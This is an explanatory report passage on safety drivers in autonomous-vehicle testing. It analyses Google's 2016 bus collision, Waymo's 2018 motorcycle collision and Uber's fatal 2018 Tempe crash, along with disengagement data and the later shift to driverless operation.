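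## When the safety driver judged wrongly: the 2016 bus and 2018 motorcycle collisions

Disengagement reports list the takeovers that drivers made, so they leave out any that a driver should have made but didn't. They also contain little about takeovers that did harm. Each happened at least once on El Camino Real, a six-lane boulevard through Mountain View. In February 2016, a Google test driver watched a bus approach but didn't take over, and the car pulled out and hit it. In October 2018, a test driver for Waymo, the new name for Google's project, steered away from a car and hit a motorcycle. As far as is known, both drivers were watching the road, unlike the test driver in the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

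### The sandbags and the bus

Some right-hand lanes on El Camino Real are wide enough for two lines of traffic. A car waiting in the middle of such a lane to turn right holds up everyone behind it who wants to go straight on. So a few weeks before the 2016 bus collision, Google had begun teaching its cars to move over to the kerb before a right turn, as human drivers do. This account comes from Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), originally part of Google's monthly report for February.

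On the afternoon of 14 February, a Lexus in self-driving mode signalled a right turn into Castro Street and moved over to the kerb. It stopped when it detected sandbags around a storm drain, of which there were just two small ones according to *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016). To get around them, the Lexus had to move back to the left within its own lane, where other vehicles were going straight on. When the light turned green, it let several cars pass, then angled left at about 2 miles per hour and hit the side of a public bus travelling at about 15 miles per hour.

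Nobody was hurt. The impact crumpled the left front of the Lexus, flattened a tyre and tore off a radar unit, which ended up wedged in the doors of the bus. The transit agency put the damage to the bus at $2,000 to $3,000 and concluded from the bus's cameras that the bus driver was not responsible. Google had blamed other drivers for its cars' earlier collisions, but this time it accepted some responsibility.

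The software had detected the bus, so the fault was probably in predicting what the bus would do. Google wrote that the software predicted the bus would yield because the Lexus was ahead of it. Urmson gave another reason at a conference in Austin a month later. He said the software had estimated that the bus didn't have enough space to get through and would stop, according to CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus*. Urmson acknowledged that the bus driver thought there was plenty of room, according to Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus*. So the software may have been wrong about both the width of the gap and the bus driver's willingness to give way.

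Pritchard found the manoeuvre surprising for a car that Google had programmed to drive conservatively. The video showed little more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle in front of it, so the Lexus could fit in only if the bus slowed down.

### Why the driver didn't brake

The test driver had been watching the bus in the mirror. According to Consumer Watchdog's summary of the crash report, he believed it would stop or slow down, and the collision came three seconds later. In that time, the bus would have covered about 20 metres at 15 miles per hour, and the Lexus less than three metres at 2 miles per hour. The Lexus needed about 15 centimetres to stop after braking began. Even if the driver had taken 0.84 seconds to respond, the average for Google's drivers after an alarm, he could have stopped it within a metre. He had time to prevent the collision, but he had made the same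 prediction as the software and saw no need to act.

The safety driver's prediction had some basis, since a bus driver who immediately noticed the Lexus moving might have been able to stop within 20 metres. Google also pointed out that human drivers misunderstand each other like this every day. But the Lexus had signalled right and then stopped at the kerb, so the bus driver had little reason to expect it to move left.

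Safety drivers take over when the car does something that looks wrong to them. This driver would presumably have braked if the software had driven toward a red light. But letting a few cars pass and then moving out in front of a bus may have looked like something he would have done himself, so he was not an independent check on this decision, however closely he was watching.

As developers make a car drive more like a person, its software and its safety driver may make the same mistakes more often. Google had just programmed the Lexus to move over to the kerb, as human drivers do, and based the car's predictions partly on examples of human behaviour. Software that learns from people can pick up their mistaken expectations, and the safety driver is likely to share some of them.

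In other situations, people and software have different weaknesses. In Austin, Urmson showed a recording of a Google car stopping at night when a cyclist riding the wrong way sped through a junction in front of it. According to Gizmodo's *What Google’s Self-Driving Car Team Learned From Hitting That Bus*, Urmson was convinced that he would have hit the cyclist if he had been driving. How much a safety driver helps depends on how often they would recognise the car's mistakes.

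Just over two weeks before the bus collision, Urmson told a California DMV workshop that Google saw little difference between having no driver and having one "who we really don't trust", as The Mercury News' *Google self-driving car hits public bus near Mountain View headquarters* (2016) reported. He was opposing a proposal to require a human operator in every self-driving car. The collision supports his doubts about human supervision, but it doesn't show that the car was ready to drive without it, because the same software would have hit the bus with nobody aboard.

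### How Google changed and tested the software

Google described the fix in its February report, so the change took about two weeks. Google said its cars would now "more deeply understand" that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield than other vehicles. Engineers had replayed the collision in the simulator, along with thousands of variations.

Reports of Urmson's talk differ on how much testing Google did. Korosec (2016), in *Google at SXSW*, wrote that Google ran about 3,500 hours of tests, while the Daily Mail's *Google admits its self driving car got it wrong* (2016) reports that he spoke of 3,500 new tests. The second version fits better with Google's practice of turning an incident into scenarios that later software releases must handle. Neither figure shows how well the new software performed.

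Moving over to the kerb was a recent improvement, and Google had presumably tested it in its usual way, with recorded drives and invented situations. Google (2016) reports, for example, that after changing the angle at which its cars turned left, the team reran the cars' entire driving history of more than two million miles with the new software.

These methods could easily have missed the problem with the bus. In most of the recorded miles, Google's cars had presumably waited in the middle of the lane, so the recordings would contain few examples of how bus drivers respond to a car that has pulled to the side and is moving back. Engineers could also invent that situation, but they would have to decide how the simulated bus behaved, and if they assumed it would yield, the Lexus would merge safely in every run. Google didn't explain how it had tested the new behaviour, but a simulator built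 on the car's wrong assumption would have been no better a check than the safety driver, who had assumed the same thing.

The announced repair was also fairly narrow. It made the software less likely to predict that a large vehicle would yield, but Google didn't mention changing how the software judged whether a bus had room to pass. Outsiders couldn't test the result. Phil Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety, raised this problem again after Waymo's cars had repeatedly broken traffic rules around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he counted what seemed to be two failed fixes and asked how anyone could be confident the next time a company said it had fixed something.

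Simpson, of Consumer Watchdog, told The Mercury News that a car should be able to merge back into the centre of a lane without sideswiping a bus. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor, said the crash had made him "no more or less optimistic". Both reactions are reasonable. One collision at walking pace is little evidence of the overall crash rate of a fleet that had driven more than a million miles in self-driving mode. But the situation was ordinary, and nothing in Google's account suggests that the driver, sensors or computers were working less well than usual.

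### The van and the motorcycle

Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) describes a collision at 7:16 on the clear, dry morning of 19 October 2018. A Chrysler Pacifica minivan was driving itself at about 21 miles per hour in the middle lane of El Camino Real. A car in the left lane began moving into the middle lane to avoid a box truck blocking two lanes. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started moving into the right-hand lane. A motorcyclist who had been behind the van had just entered that lane to overtake, at about 28 miles per hour. The motorcycle and the van's right rear corner collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

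The driver was focused on the car and didn't see the motorcyclist, according to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a statement by its chief executive, John Krafcik. The motorcycle was going about 7 miles per hour faster than the van, or roughly three metres per second. Two seconds before it reached the van's rear corner, it would have been about six metres behind and may still have been in the van's lane. If the driver had looked in his right-hand mirror at that moment, he could have seen an empty lane. Krafcik doesn't mention whether the driver looked.

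It is also unclear how urgent the situation was. Krafcik wrote that the car had moved "abruptly" toward the van's lane and that the driver thought it was about to hit him. The report to the DMV mentions only a car beginning to change lanes and a cautious driver. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) described it as curious that the driver had swerved at such a low speed, unless the car was merging directly into the van.

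Google's rule of taking over at any hint of danger is good if taking over is nearly harmless. Torcellini's hard braking for the utility truck in 2014 carried little risk, at least with nobody close behind. Steering into another lane is riskier because the driver also needs to know what is in that lane. The van's driver could look in only one direction at a time, whereas its sensors covered all of them at once. When he took over and changed lanes, he overrode a system that had detected the motorcycle, and he didn't take the motorcycle into account himself.

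### Waymo's claim that its software would have avoided the collision

Krafcik wrote that Waymo's technology "would have avoided the collision by taking a safer course of action". He said the software had correctly predicted what both the car and the motorcyclist would do. When Waymo simulated the event without the takeover, the van slowed and moved slightly within its own lane.

This is Waymo's own claim, and TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* pointed out that the company had released no data that would let anyone else check it. Waymo also had a strong interest in the result. On 30 October, 11 days after the collision, California gave it permission to test without backup drivers, as Pulse Nigeria noted in a story from Business Insider.

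Waymo should be able to establish part of the claim easily from the van's log, which would record whether the software had detected the motorcycle and where it predicted the motorcycle would go. But the simulated outcome depends on how the simulated car and motorcyclist behaved, a weakness that also affected the replays in Google's first disengagement report. If the van had slowed sharply while the motorcycle was still directly behind it, the motorcycle might have hit the back of the van, but a motorcyclist already in the right-hand lane could have ridden past.

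The crash report supports Waymo on this point, since it places the motorcycle in the right-hand lane just before the collision. A driving instructor would probably also recommend slowing down and staying in lane. Two years earlier, Waymo (2016) had written that its software recognised motorcycles weaving between lanes and moved aside to give them room when this was safe. Although this is also the company's description of its own product, it suggests that engineers had worked on passing motorcycles well before the collision. Waymo's claim is therefore plausible, but it is unverified.

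Even if the claim is true, it can't show that the software was generally the better driver. Waymo replayed this event because a human had made a mistake, so the software only had to do better than a driver who had erred. The 13 simulated contacts from 2014 and 2015 had the opposite bias, because they came from takeovers in which the human had succeeded. A fair comparison would need to include every takeover, even those that made no difference.

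### Harmful takeovers in the statistics

Waymo ticked "Conventional Mode" on the crash form, and Krafcik called the event "a manual collision". Both descriptions are accurate for the moment of impact, when a person was driving. But a count of crashes in self-driving mode would leave this one out, although it began when the safety driver took over during a test.

Old cases are also hard to find. The California DMV has archived its collision reports from before 2019, and anyone requesting one must give the manufacturer and the date (California DMV, 2026). A researcher looking for unknown cases of harmful takeovers would therefore have to guess when they happened.

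In 2015, Google argued that passengers could make its cars less safe by intervening when they shouldn't. In the 2018 motorcycle collision, an intervention did cause harm, even though the person who intervened was a trained safety driver. This one case doesn't show how often that happens.

### How much protection a safety driver adds

Templeton's estimate treated the crew and the car as one system, multiplying the car's error rate by the rate at which the crew missed errors. The two collisions show what this calculation can leave out. The following example uses only invented numbers and assumes that every error the driver misses leads to a collision.

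Suppose the car makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, and its driver misses one error in 100. In a million miles, the car makes 100 errors. If the driver is equally likely to miss any of them, one goes uncorrected.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 errors are hard for both the software and the driver to recognise, as the bus was, and that the driver misses half of those. The driver still misses only one in 100 of the other 90. The number that get through is

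10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.01 = 5.9,

or nearly six times as many as before. Closer attention to the easy errors would barely help, because even a driver who caught every one of them would still miss five.

If the driver also takes over 1,000 times in those million miles when the car would have been fine, and one in 500 of these takeovers causes a collision, that adds two collisions.

| Assumption | Collisions per million miles | Average distance between collisions |
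|---|---|---|
| Nobody to take over | 100 | 10,000 miles |
| Driver's misses are independent of the car's errors | 1 | 1,000,000 miles |
| Driver misses half of the ten hard errors | 5.9 | about 170,000 miles |
| Some unnecessary takeovers also cause collisions | 7.9 | about 127,000 miles |

The driver is still very useful, since 7.9 collisions are far fewer than 100, but the car and driver together are less safe than the second row suggests.

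The driver prevents fewer collisions as the software improves. Suppose engineers reduce the car's errors to one in a million miles while the driver makes as many unnecessary takeovers as before. Over a million miles, the driver would then prevent almost one collision but cause two, so the car would be safer without the driver. With these numbers, the driver causes more collisions than they prevent once the car goes more than about 470,000 miles between errors. In practice, drivers who came to trust the car would probably take over less often and so cause less harm, but they might also catch fewer errors.

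Google's early record gives only a rough idea of how many errors its drivers missed. According to Pritchard, Google reported that its cars had driven about 400,000 miles on city streets near its headquarters between September 2014 and November 2015 without causing a collision. In the replays from about the same period, drivers had prevented ten contacts that Google attributed to its own cars. The driver of the Lexus missed such an error less than three months after that period ended. The ten earlier catches, even with no known misses, are too few to show that the miss rate was low, because drivers who missed one such error in four would still have about a 6% chance of catching ten in a row.

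## Uber's test cars and the death in Tempe, 2016 to 2018

The drivers in both collisions on El Camino Real were watching the road but misjudged what they saw. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, the safety driver of an Uber test car was looking down until about a second before the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. How closely drivers watch the road depends partly on how often they have to intervene, and leaked documents give figures for these interventions from a year before the crash.

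### How often Uber's cars needed help

The ride-hailing company Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015. In March 2017 the technology site Recode obtained internal documents about Uber's test cars in Pennsylvania, Arizona and California. The documents used three different measures.

Miles per intervention was the average distance a car drove before the safety driver took over for almost any reason, such as unclear lane markings or bad weather. The measure excluded accidental disengagements and those at the end of a journey, according to International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. Morris (2017), in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*, reported that Uber's cars averaged 0.8 miles per intervention in the week ending 8 March, slightly worse than 0.9 miles in late January.

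Miles per critical intervention counted only takeovers that kept the car from hitting a person or causing more than $5,000 of damage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Leaked documents show Uber’s self-driving car fleet is prone to accidents* (2017). Fleet Management Weekly gives weekly figures of 125, 50, 160, 115 and 196 miles, starting in early February. The third measure, for comfort, was miles between "bad experiences" such as hard stops and jerky driving. It fell from 4.5 miles in mid-January to 2 miles by February.

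A driver averaging 20 miles per hour in early March would have taken over every two or three minutes and prevented serious harm about once every ten hours. About one takeover in 245 was critical.

The fleet was driving about 18,000 miles a week by February, according to the Recode article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Alphabet’s Autonomous Cars Had to Be Adjusted in Every Mile They Drove* (the headline names the wrong company). That implies roughly 90 critical interventions in the best week and 360 in the worst. With counts this large, chance alone would change the average distance between them by about 10%, too little to explain its tripling from one week to the next. Changes in routes, weather or the way Uber classified events must have caused much of the difference, so the rise to 196 miles is weak evidence that the software was improving.

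Results on a single route are even harder to interpret. Anand, in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, reported that Uber's cars drove 449 miles on a loop at Arizona State University in the week of 5 March without a critical intervention. In its report, Uber called this a "strong improvement". But even if the cars needed a critical intervention once every 196 miles on average, they would have had about a 10% chance of driving that far without one by luck.

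The other widely quoted figure, 13 miles per intervention, comes from a New York Times report published days after the crash. This was Uber's target for Arizona, and 12 News reported that the cars were struggling to meet it. Later accounts, including *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, gave it as the rate Uber had reportedly achieved, but the cars presumably averaged fewer miles between interventions. Wakabayshi (2018), in *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, also reported that the cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles.

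According to Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, the same New York Times report said Waymo's cars in California averaged nearly 5,600 miles between interventions. That is more than 400 times Uber's target, but Waymo counted only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. Uber's critical interventions are better compared with Google's simulated contacts, which averaged one every 32,600 miles in 2014 and 2015. Google even counted contacts with traffic cones, which would rarely cause $5,000 of damage. Google checked its cases in a simulator, though, while Uber may have relied on its drivers' impressions. Even so, Uber's figure of 196 miles is so much lower that its cars almost certainly needed a driver to prevent a collision far more often.

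### Red lights and dents

In December 2016, Uber's test cars ran red lights in San Francisco. Uber first blamed a safety driver, but reports in February 2017 attributed the problem to the self-driving software (Fortune, 2018).

If the software was driving, the safety driver also failed to brake. Running a red light is about the easiest mistake for a safety driver to catch, since anyone looking ahead can see the light. The later explanation reflects worse on Uber, but it does not clear the driver. Blaming only the driver would also have been a bad way to improve the car, because it gives engineers no reason to look for a fault in the software.

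A few days before the Tempe crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck operation, reportedly told senior managers in an email that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. He said a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Fortune (2018) quoted the email, which had been leaked to The Information.

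*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the Tempe crash by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It includes Uber's own records of 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a pedestrian vandalised it. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent bollard, and in the other, the safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

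Miller may also have counted minor scrapes and damage during manual driving. If so, both accounts could be accurate, and the number of crashes in self-driving mode would be a poor measure of how carefully Uber ran its tests.

### From two people to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, a safety driver and a software operator. The operator, whom Uber called an "event tagger," made notes on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the safety driver.

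Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet on the centre console had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. By the time of the crash, it had 40 cars and 254 vehicle operators in Tempe. While the car was moving, drivers could record only events that took one or two touches. After a takeover, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for the rest, and drivers were to press one if they could. Drivers were therefore expected to use the tablet just after taking control, when they were likely to need to watch the road.

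The second person in Uber's test cars could spot hazards, and the NTSB described the role as a reminder to drivers of their own responsibilities. An Uber spokesman defined the job more narrowly, saying the second person had been there purely for data work and not for safety. Some employees had told managers that working alone would make it harder to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people.

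Rafaela Vasquez, the driver in the Tempe crash, began training as an event tagger, but Uber switched her to training as a sole operator on 25 October 2017.

### The last six seconds

Vasquez's car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route on the night of the crash. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was going about 44 miles per hour. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away.

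The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. It gave each class a typical goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It could not calculate speed or direction from the single position that remained, so after most of these changes it predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was.

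| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along that lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
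| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved 5.6 metres between 5.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact, more than the width of a lane. The sensors recorded this movement, but the software repeatedly discarded the history needed to recognise it. The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted from her movement that she would cross.

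At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer steer around her, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 metres per second cubed.

In such an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". The company was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing, and it expected the driver to deal with real emergencies. But the car gave no alert when the second began, and it travelled about 19 metres in that time.

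When the second ended, the car still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact, so 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Based on the recorded speeds, a rough estimate is that the car would have hit her at about 30 miles per hour if it had started to brake 1.2 seconds before the crash, within both of Uber's limits. If the braking had built up at the faster rate Uber later allowed, 20 metres per second cubed, the impact would have been at a little over 20 miles per hour. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have lowered the impact speed, but much less than removing it and letting the car brake more sharply.

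### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that could warn the driver of a pedestrian ahead and brake automatically. It was active when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands.

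Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and had an interest in a good result. Thatcham Research, a more independent British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model toward a motorised dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

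In Volvo's simulation, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver who responded in 0.84 seconds, the average for Google's drivers after an alarm, would have had more than enough time to stop. If Uber's software had alerted the same driver at the start of its one-second delay, the driver would have begun to brake about a third of a second before impact and slowed the car by only a few miles per hour. Losing Volvo's early warning therefore probably mattered more than the missing alert from Uber's software.

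### What the driver could see

Vasquez couldn't see the software's mistakes from her seat. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress, but not how the software had classified nearby objects. A colleague with a laptop might have seen more, but could not have repaired the software in time after noticing a wrong label, because less than six seconds passed between the first detection and the impact.

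The driver's only useful correction was to take control of the car. She needed to see a person in the road, notice that the car wasn't slowing, and brake, but she didn't need to know what was wrong with the software.

Video from the car makes the road look darker than it was. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, so the crash looks almost impossible to avoid. After seeing the video, Tempe's police chief initially said that the crash would have been difficult to avoid. Four nights later, an officer drove the car toward a colleague standing near the same place in dark clothes with a bicycle, and saw her from about 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew where to look, so the test shows that there was enough light to see her at that distance, but an ordinary driver might not have noticed her from so far away.

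The NTSB made a more cautious estimate. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was coming out of a bend, where even an attentive driver might not have been looking in her direction. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres away, as she entered the next lane. From there, an attentive driver could have taken about two seconds to begin full braking and still stopped in time.

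Even this seems to underestimate the time available. A car braking steadily to a stop from 44 miles per hour covers half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed. With the road grip that police measured, it needed about 21 metres to stop, so in principle a driver could have avoided the collision by braking as late as 1.2 seconds before it. Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

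The safety driver told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but according to its records she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Her video service account had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. At 44 miles per hour, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time.

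### Why people stop watching

The NTSB attributed the distraction to "automation complacency", or insufficient monitoring of an automated system that rarely fails. It cited studies of industrial monitoring and air traffic control, among others, and research showing that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The car had last alerted her to take over more than 19 minutes before the crash, and she had taken control three seconds after the alert.

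Complacency may not be the whole explanation. A driver whose attention drifts after hours of watching an uneventful road has a different problem from one who starts a television show before setting out. Both problems are more likely when the car usually manages by itself. Shorter shifts would help the first driver much more than the second, who needs someone to check what they are doing.

Uber had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors checked so rarely that they probably missed others, so the crash can't be blamed on one unusually careless employee. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

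Google had seen the problem years earlier. In a trial in 2011 and 2012, employees who used its self-driving cars stopped watching the road, and one fell asleep at 55 miles per hour. A professional test driver at Waymo also reportedly fell asleep in 2018. Training and a job supervising the car should make this less likely, but they can't rule it out. We can't tell from one report how often trained drivers fall asleep.

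Uber's intervention rates suggest that its drivers may have had less to do over time. In March 2017, a driver who had to act every two or three minutes would have struggled to follow a television show. If the cars had reached the target of 13 miles between interventions, and Uber still counted interventions in the same way, the gap would have been about 40 minutes at the same average speed. Uber removed the second person from the cars during the same period, so drivers may have had nobody beside them to notice if they stopped watching the road.

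### The case for safety drivers

Templeton, writing after the crash, accepted that testing with safety drivers puts the public at risk, but compared it to teaching a teenager to drive. The learner eventually has to leave the car park, and an instructor, sometimes with a second brake pedal, makes this acceptably safe. Templeton argued that self-driving cars also have to go on public roads, because nobody would trust one that had driven only in a simulator and on test tracks.

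His standard was that a car and its crew together should be about as safe as an ordinary driver. He argued that the public already accepts that level of risk from people delivering pizza and gets much less in return. The standard is reasonable but can be very demanding.

In Uber's best week in early 2017, its test cars averaged one critical intervention every 196 miles. If every missed intervention led to a police-reported accident, Uber's drivers could miss no more than one in about 2,550 and still match Templeton's figure of 500,000 miles per accident for ordinary drivers. With about 90 critical interventions a week across the fleet, they could miss only about one every six months.

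Improving the car doesn't necessarily make the tests safer. Templeton suggested that there may be a "valley of danger", in which a car is good enough to make its safety driver complacent but not good enough to drive unsupervised. Suppose the driver has to intervene every 200 miles to prevent a collision, and misses one in 1,000 of these moments. The car then has a collision every 200,000 miles. Now suppose engineers improve the car so that the driver has to intervene only every 2,000 miles, but the driver gets bored and misses one in 50. The car then has a collision every 100,000 miles, twice as often as before.

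One death is too few to establish a rate, but it is hard to reconcile with Templeton's standard. He estimated that human drivers kill a pedestrian about once every 600 million miles. At 18,000 miles a week, Uber's fleet would have needed more than 600 years to drive that far.

The Tempe crash is evidence against using one unmonitored driver, late at night, in a car that suppressed its own emergency braking, but it doesn't defeat the general argument for safety drivers. Templeton himself recommended two people and expected gaze monitoring to become common. He also suggested that a car should sound an alert whenever it ignores what may be a false detection. Uber's car gave no alert during action suppression.

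### Who was responsible

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan.

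It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Under an order the governor had signed that month, a company testing empty cars had to submit a written statement that the cars met a few basic requirements. Uber didn't have to submit anything because its cars had someone inside. Arizona in effect treated a person in the seat as a sufficient safeguard and didn't ask how the company would make sure that person was watching.

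In March 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez, the driver, faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This outcome fits the finding on probable cause, but only Uber could restore a second crew member or reconnect a car's brakes.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018 in Pittsburgh. Its engineers had changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's warning and braking system could stay on while the software drove. They had gradually removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of an impact. The software now kept an object's previous positions when the object's class changed, and it included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's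 possible goals.

Uber replayed the crash in simulation with a version of the software from September 2018. It reported that the car would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. This is the company's own result for a case its engineers had studied closely, so it doesn't show how well the software would handle a different pedestrian. A takeover could have prevented the collision with about a second to spare, but a lasting correction required new software, and the version that reportedly would have avoided her came six months later.

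Uber also put a second person back in the car. The person behind the wheel now only watched the road and took over when necessary, and could do this for at most four hours a shift, with a break after two. The other person made the notes and also watched the road. Pennsylvania's guidance of July 2018 called for either a second person or enhanced training for a single driver in tests above 25 miles per hour. State officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance.

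A new camera system tracked where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The system would probably have caught Vasquez on her first lap, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds. It couldn't detect when a driver was looking at the road but thinking about something else, or when a driver saw a hazard and misjudged it, as Google's driver did with the bus.

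At first, Uber tested the new arrangements only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 miles per hour. At that speed, a car needs about a third of the braking distance it needs at 44.

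## Taking the human out of the car, 2015 to 2026

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars. Google had been working toward a car with nobody aboard who could take over, partly because employees in its 2011 and 2012 trial had stopped watching the road. Google first carried a member of the public in such a car in Austin, Texas, more than two years before the crash.

### Steve Mahan's ride

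On 20 October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through residential streets in one of Google's small prototypes. Waymo (2023) calls him the first person to ride in a fully autonomous car with no human driver. KERA News' *Ghost Ride* (2016) reports that the car had no steering wheel or pedals and took him from a park in northeast Austin to a doctor's office.

Mahan had ridden in Google's Prius in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort, and again in 2014 in a closed car park. In Austin, the employee who had been his test driver watched from the pavement. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* describes the car handling four-way stops, a school bus, a pedestrian with a pushchair and left turns across oncoming traffic.

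Google's engineers had noticed in early 2015 that the cars were going longer without anyone intervening. Fairfield, one of the engineers, said in NZ Herald's *Google says it has driven more than 2 million miles* that the company then scrutinised the car's performance for six months before letting Mahan go alone. California still required a driver in the seat during tests, but Austin had no rules on testing self-driving cars, according to NOLN's *Google's Historic Journey in Austin*. Google's other cars in Austin typically carried a test driver and a second employee who collected data, as The Texas Tribune's *Here's What it's Like to Ride in a Google Self-driving Car* (2015) reported.

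Google's cars in California still needed their drivers. In November 2015, the month after Mahan's ride, drivers there made two takeovers that Google later classified as preventing a contact.

This doesn't mean that Google was reckless in Austin. If Mahan's ride was five miles long, a car with the California average of one simulated contact every 32,600 miles would complete about 6,500 such rides for each contact. His ride was therefore very likely to go well even if his car was no better than the average Google test car. For the same reason, its success is very weak evidence of how the car would have done over a million miles. Waymo's driverless cars now cover more than four million miles a week, and at the 2015 rate they would have about 120 contacts a week.

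Google also chose the route and the day, and could have postponed the ride if a road crew had turned up that morning. A taxi service has to handle whatever conditions arise anywhere in its operational design domain, including roadworks set up an hour earlier. A row of cones like the one on West Middlefield Road could have left Mahan in a stopped car with no steering wheel.

Google evidently didn't treat the ride as proof that its cars were ready. Over the following months, the fleet drove another million miles in four states with test drivers, one of whom was in the Lexus that hit the bus.

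### From the front seat to the back

In late 2017, Waymo moved the employee from the driver's seat to the back seat in some of its minivans in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. The employee could still watch how the car behaved and help if it got stuck, but couldn't brake for a pedestrian, so the car had to avoid collisions by itself.

Waymo launched its taxi service around Phoenix in 2018 but was still expanding the driverless part of it in 2020. By then its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Waymo began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024.

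Waymo still goes through similar stages in new cities. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026) describes tests in San Diego with a safety driver, then rides without one for employees, then rides for the public. Testing lasted 14 to 15 months in Atlanta and Dallas, according to PhillyVoice (2026).

Companies also bring back safety drivers to test new vehicles. In July 2026, Waymo began self-driving tests of a modified Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a driver at the wheel, although its Jaguars had been carrying passengers without one for years. A company therefore has to show that each combination of vehicle and software is ready for the roads it will drive on.

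### Where the crew's jobs went

Removing two people from a test car left several jobs for someone or something else to do.

| Job in a test car | Who did it in 2015 | Who or what does it in a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
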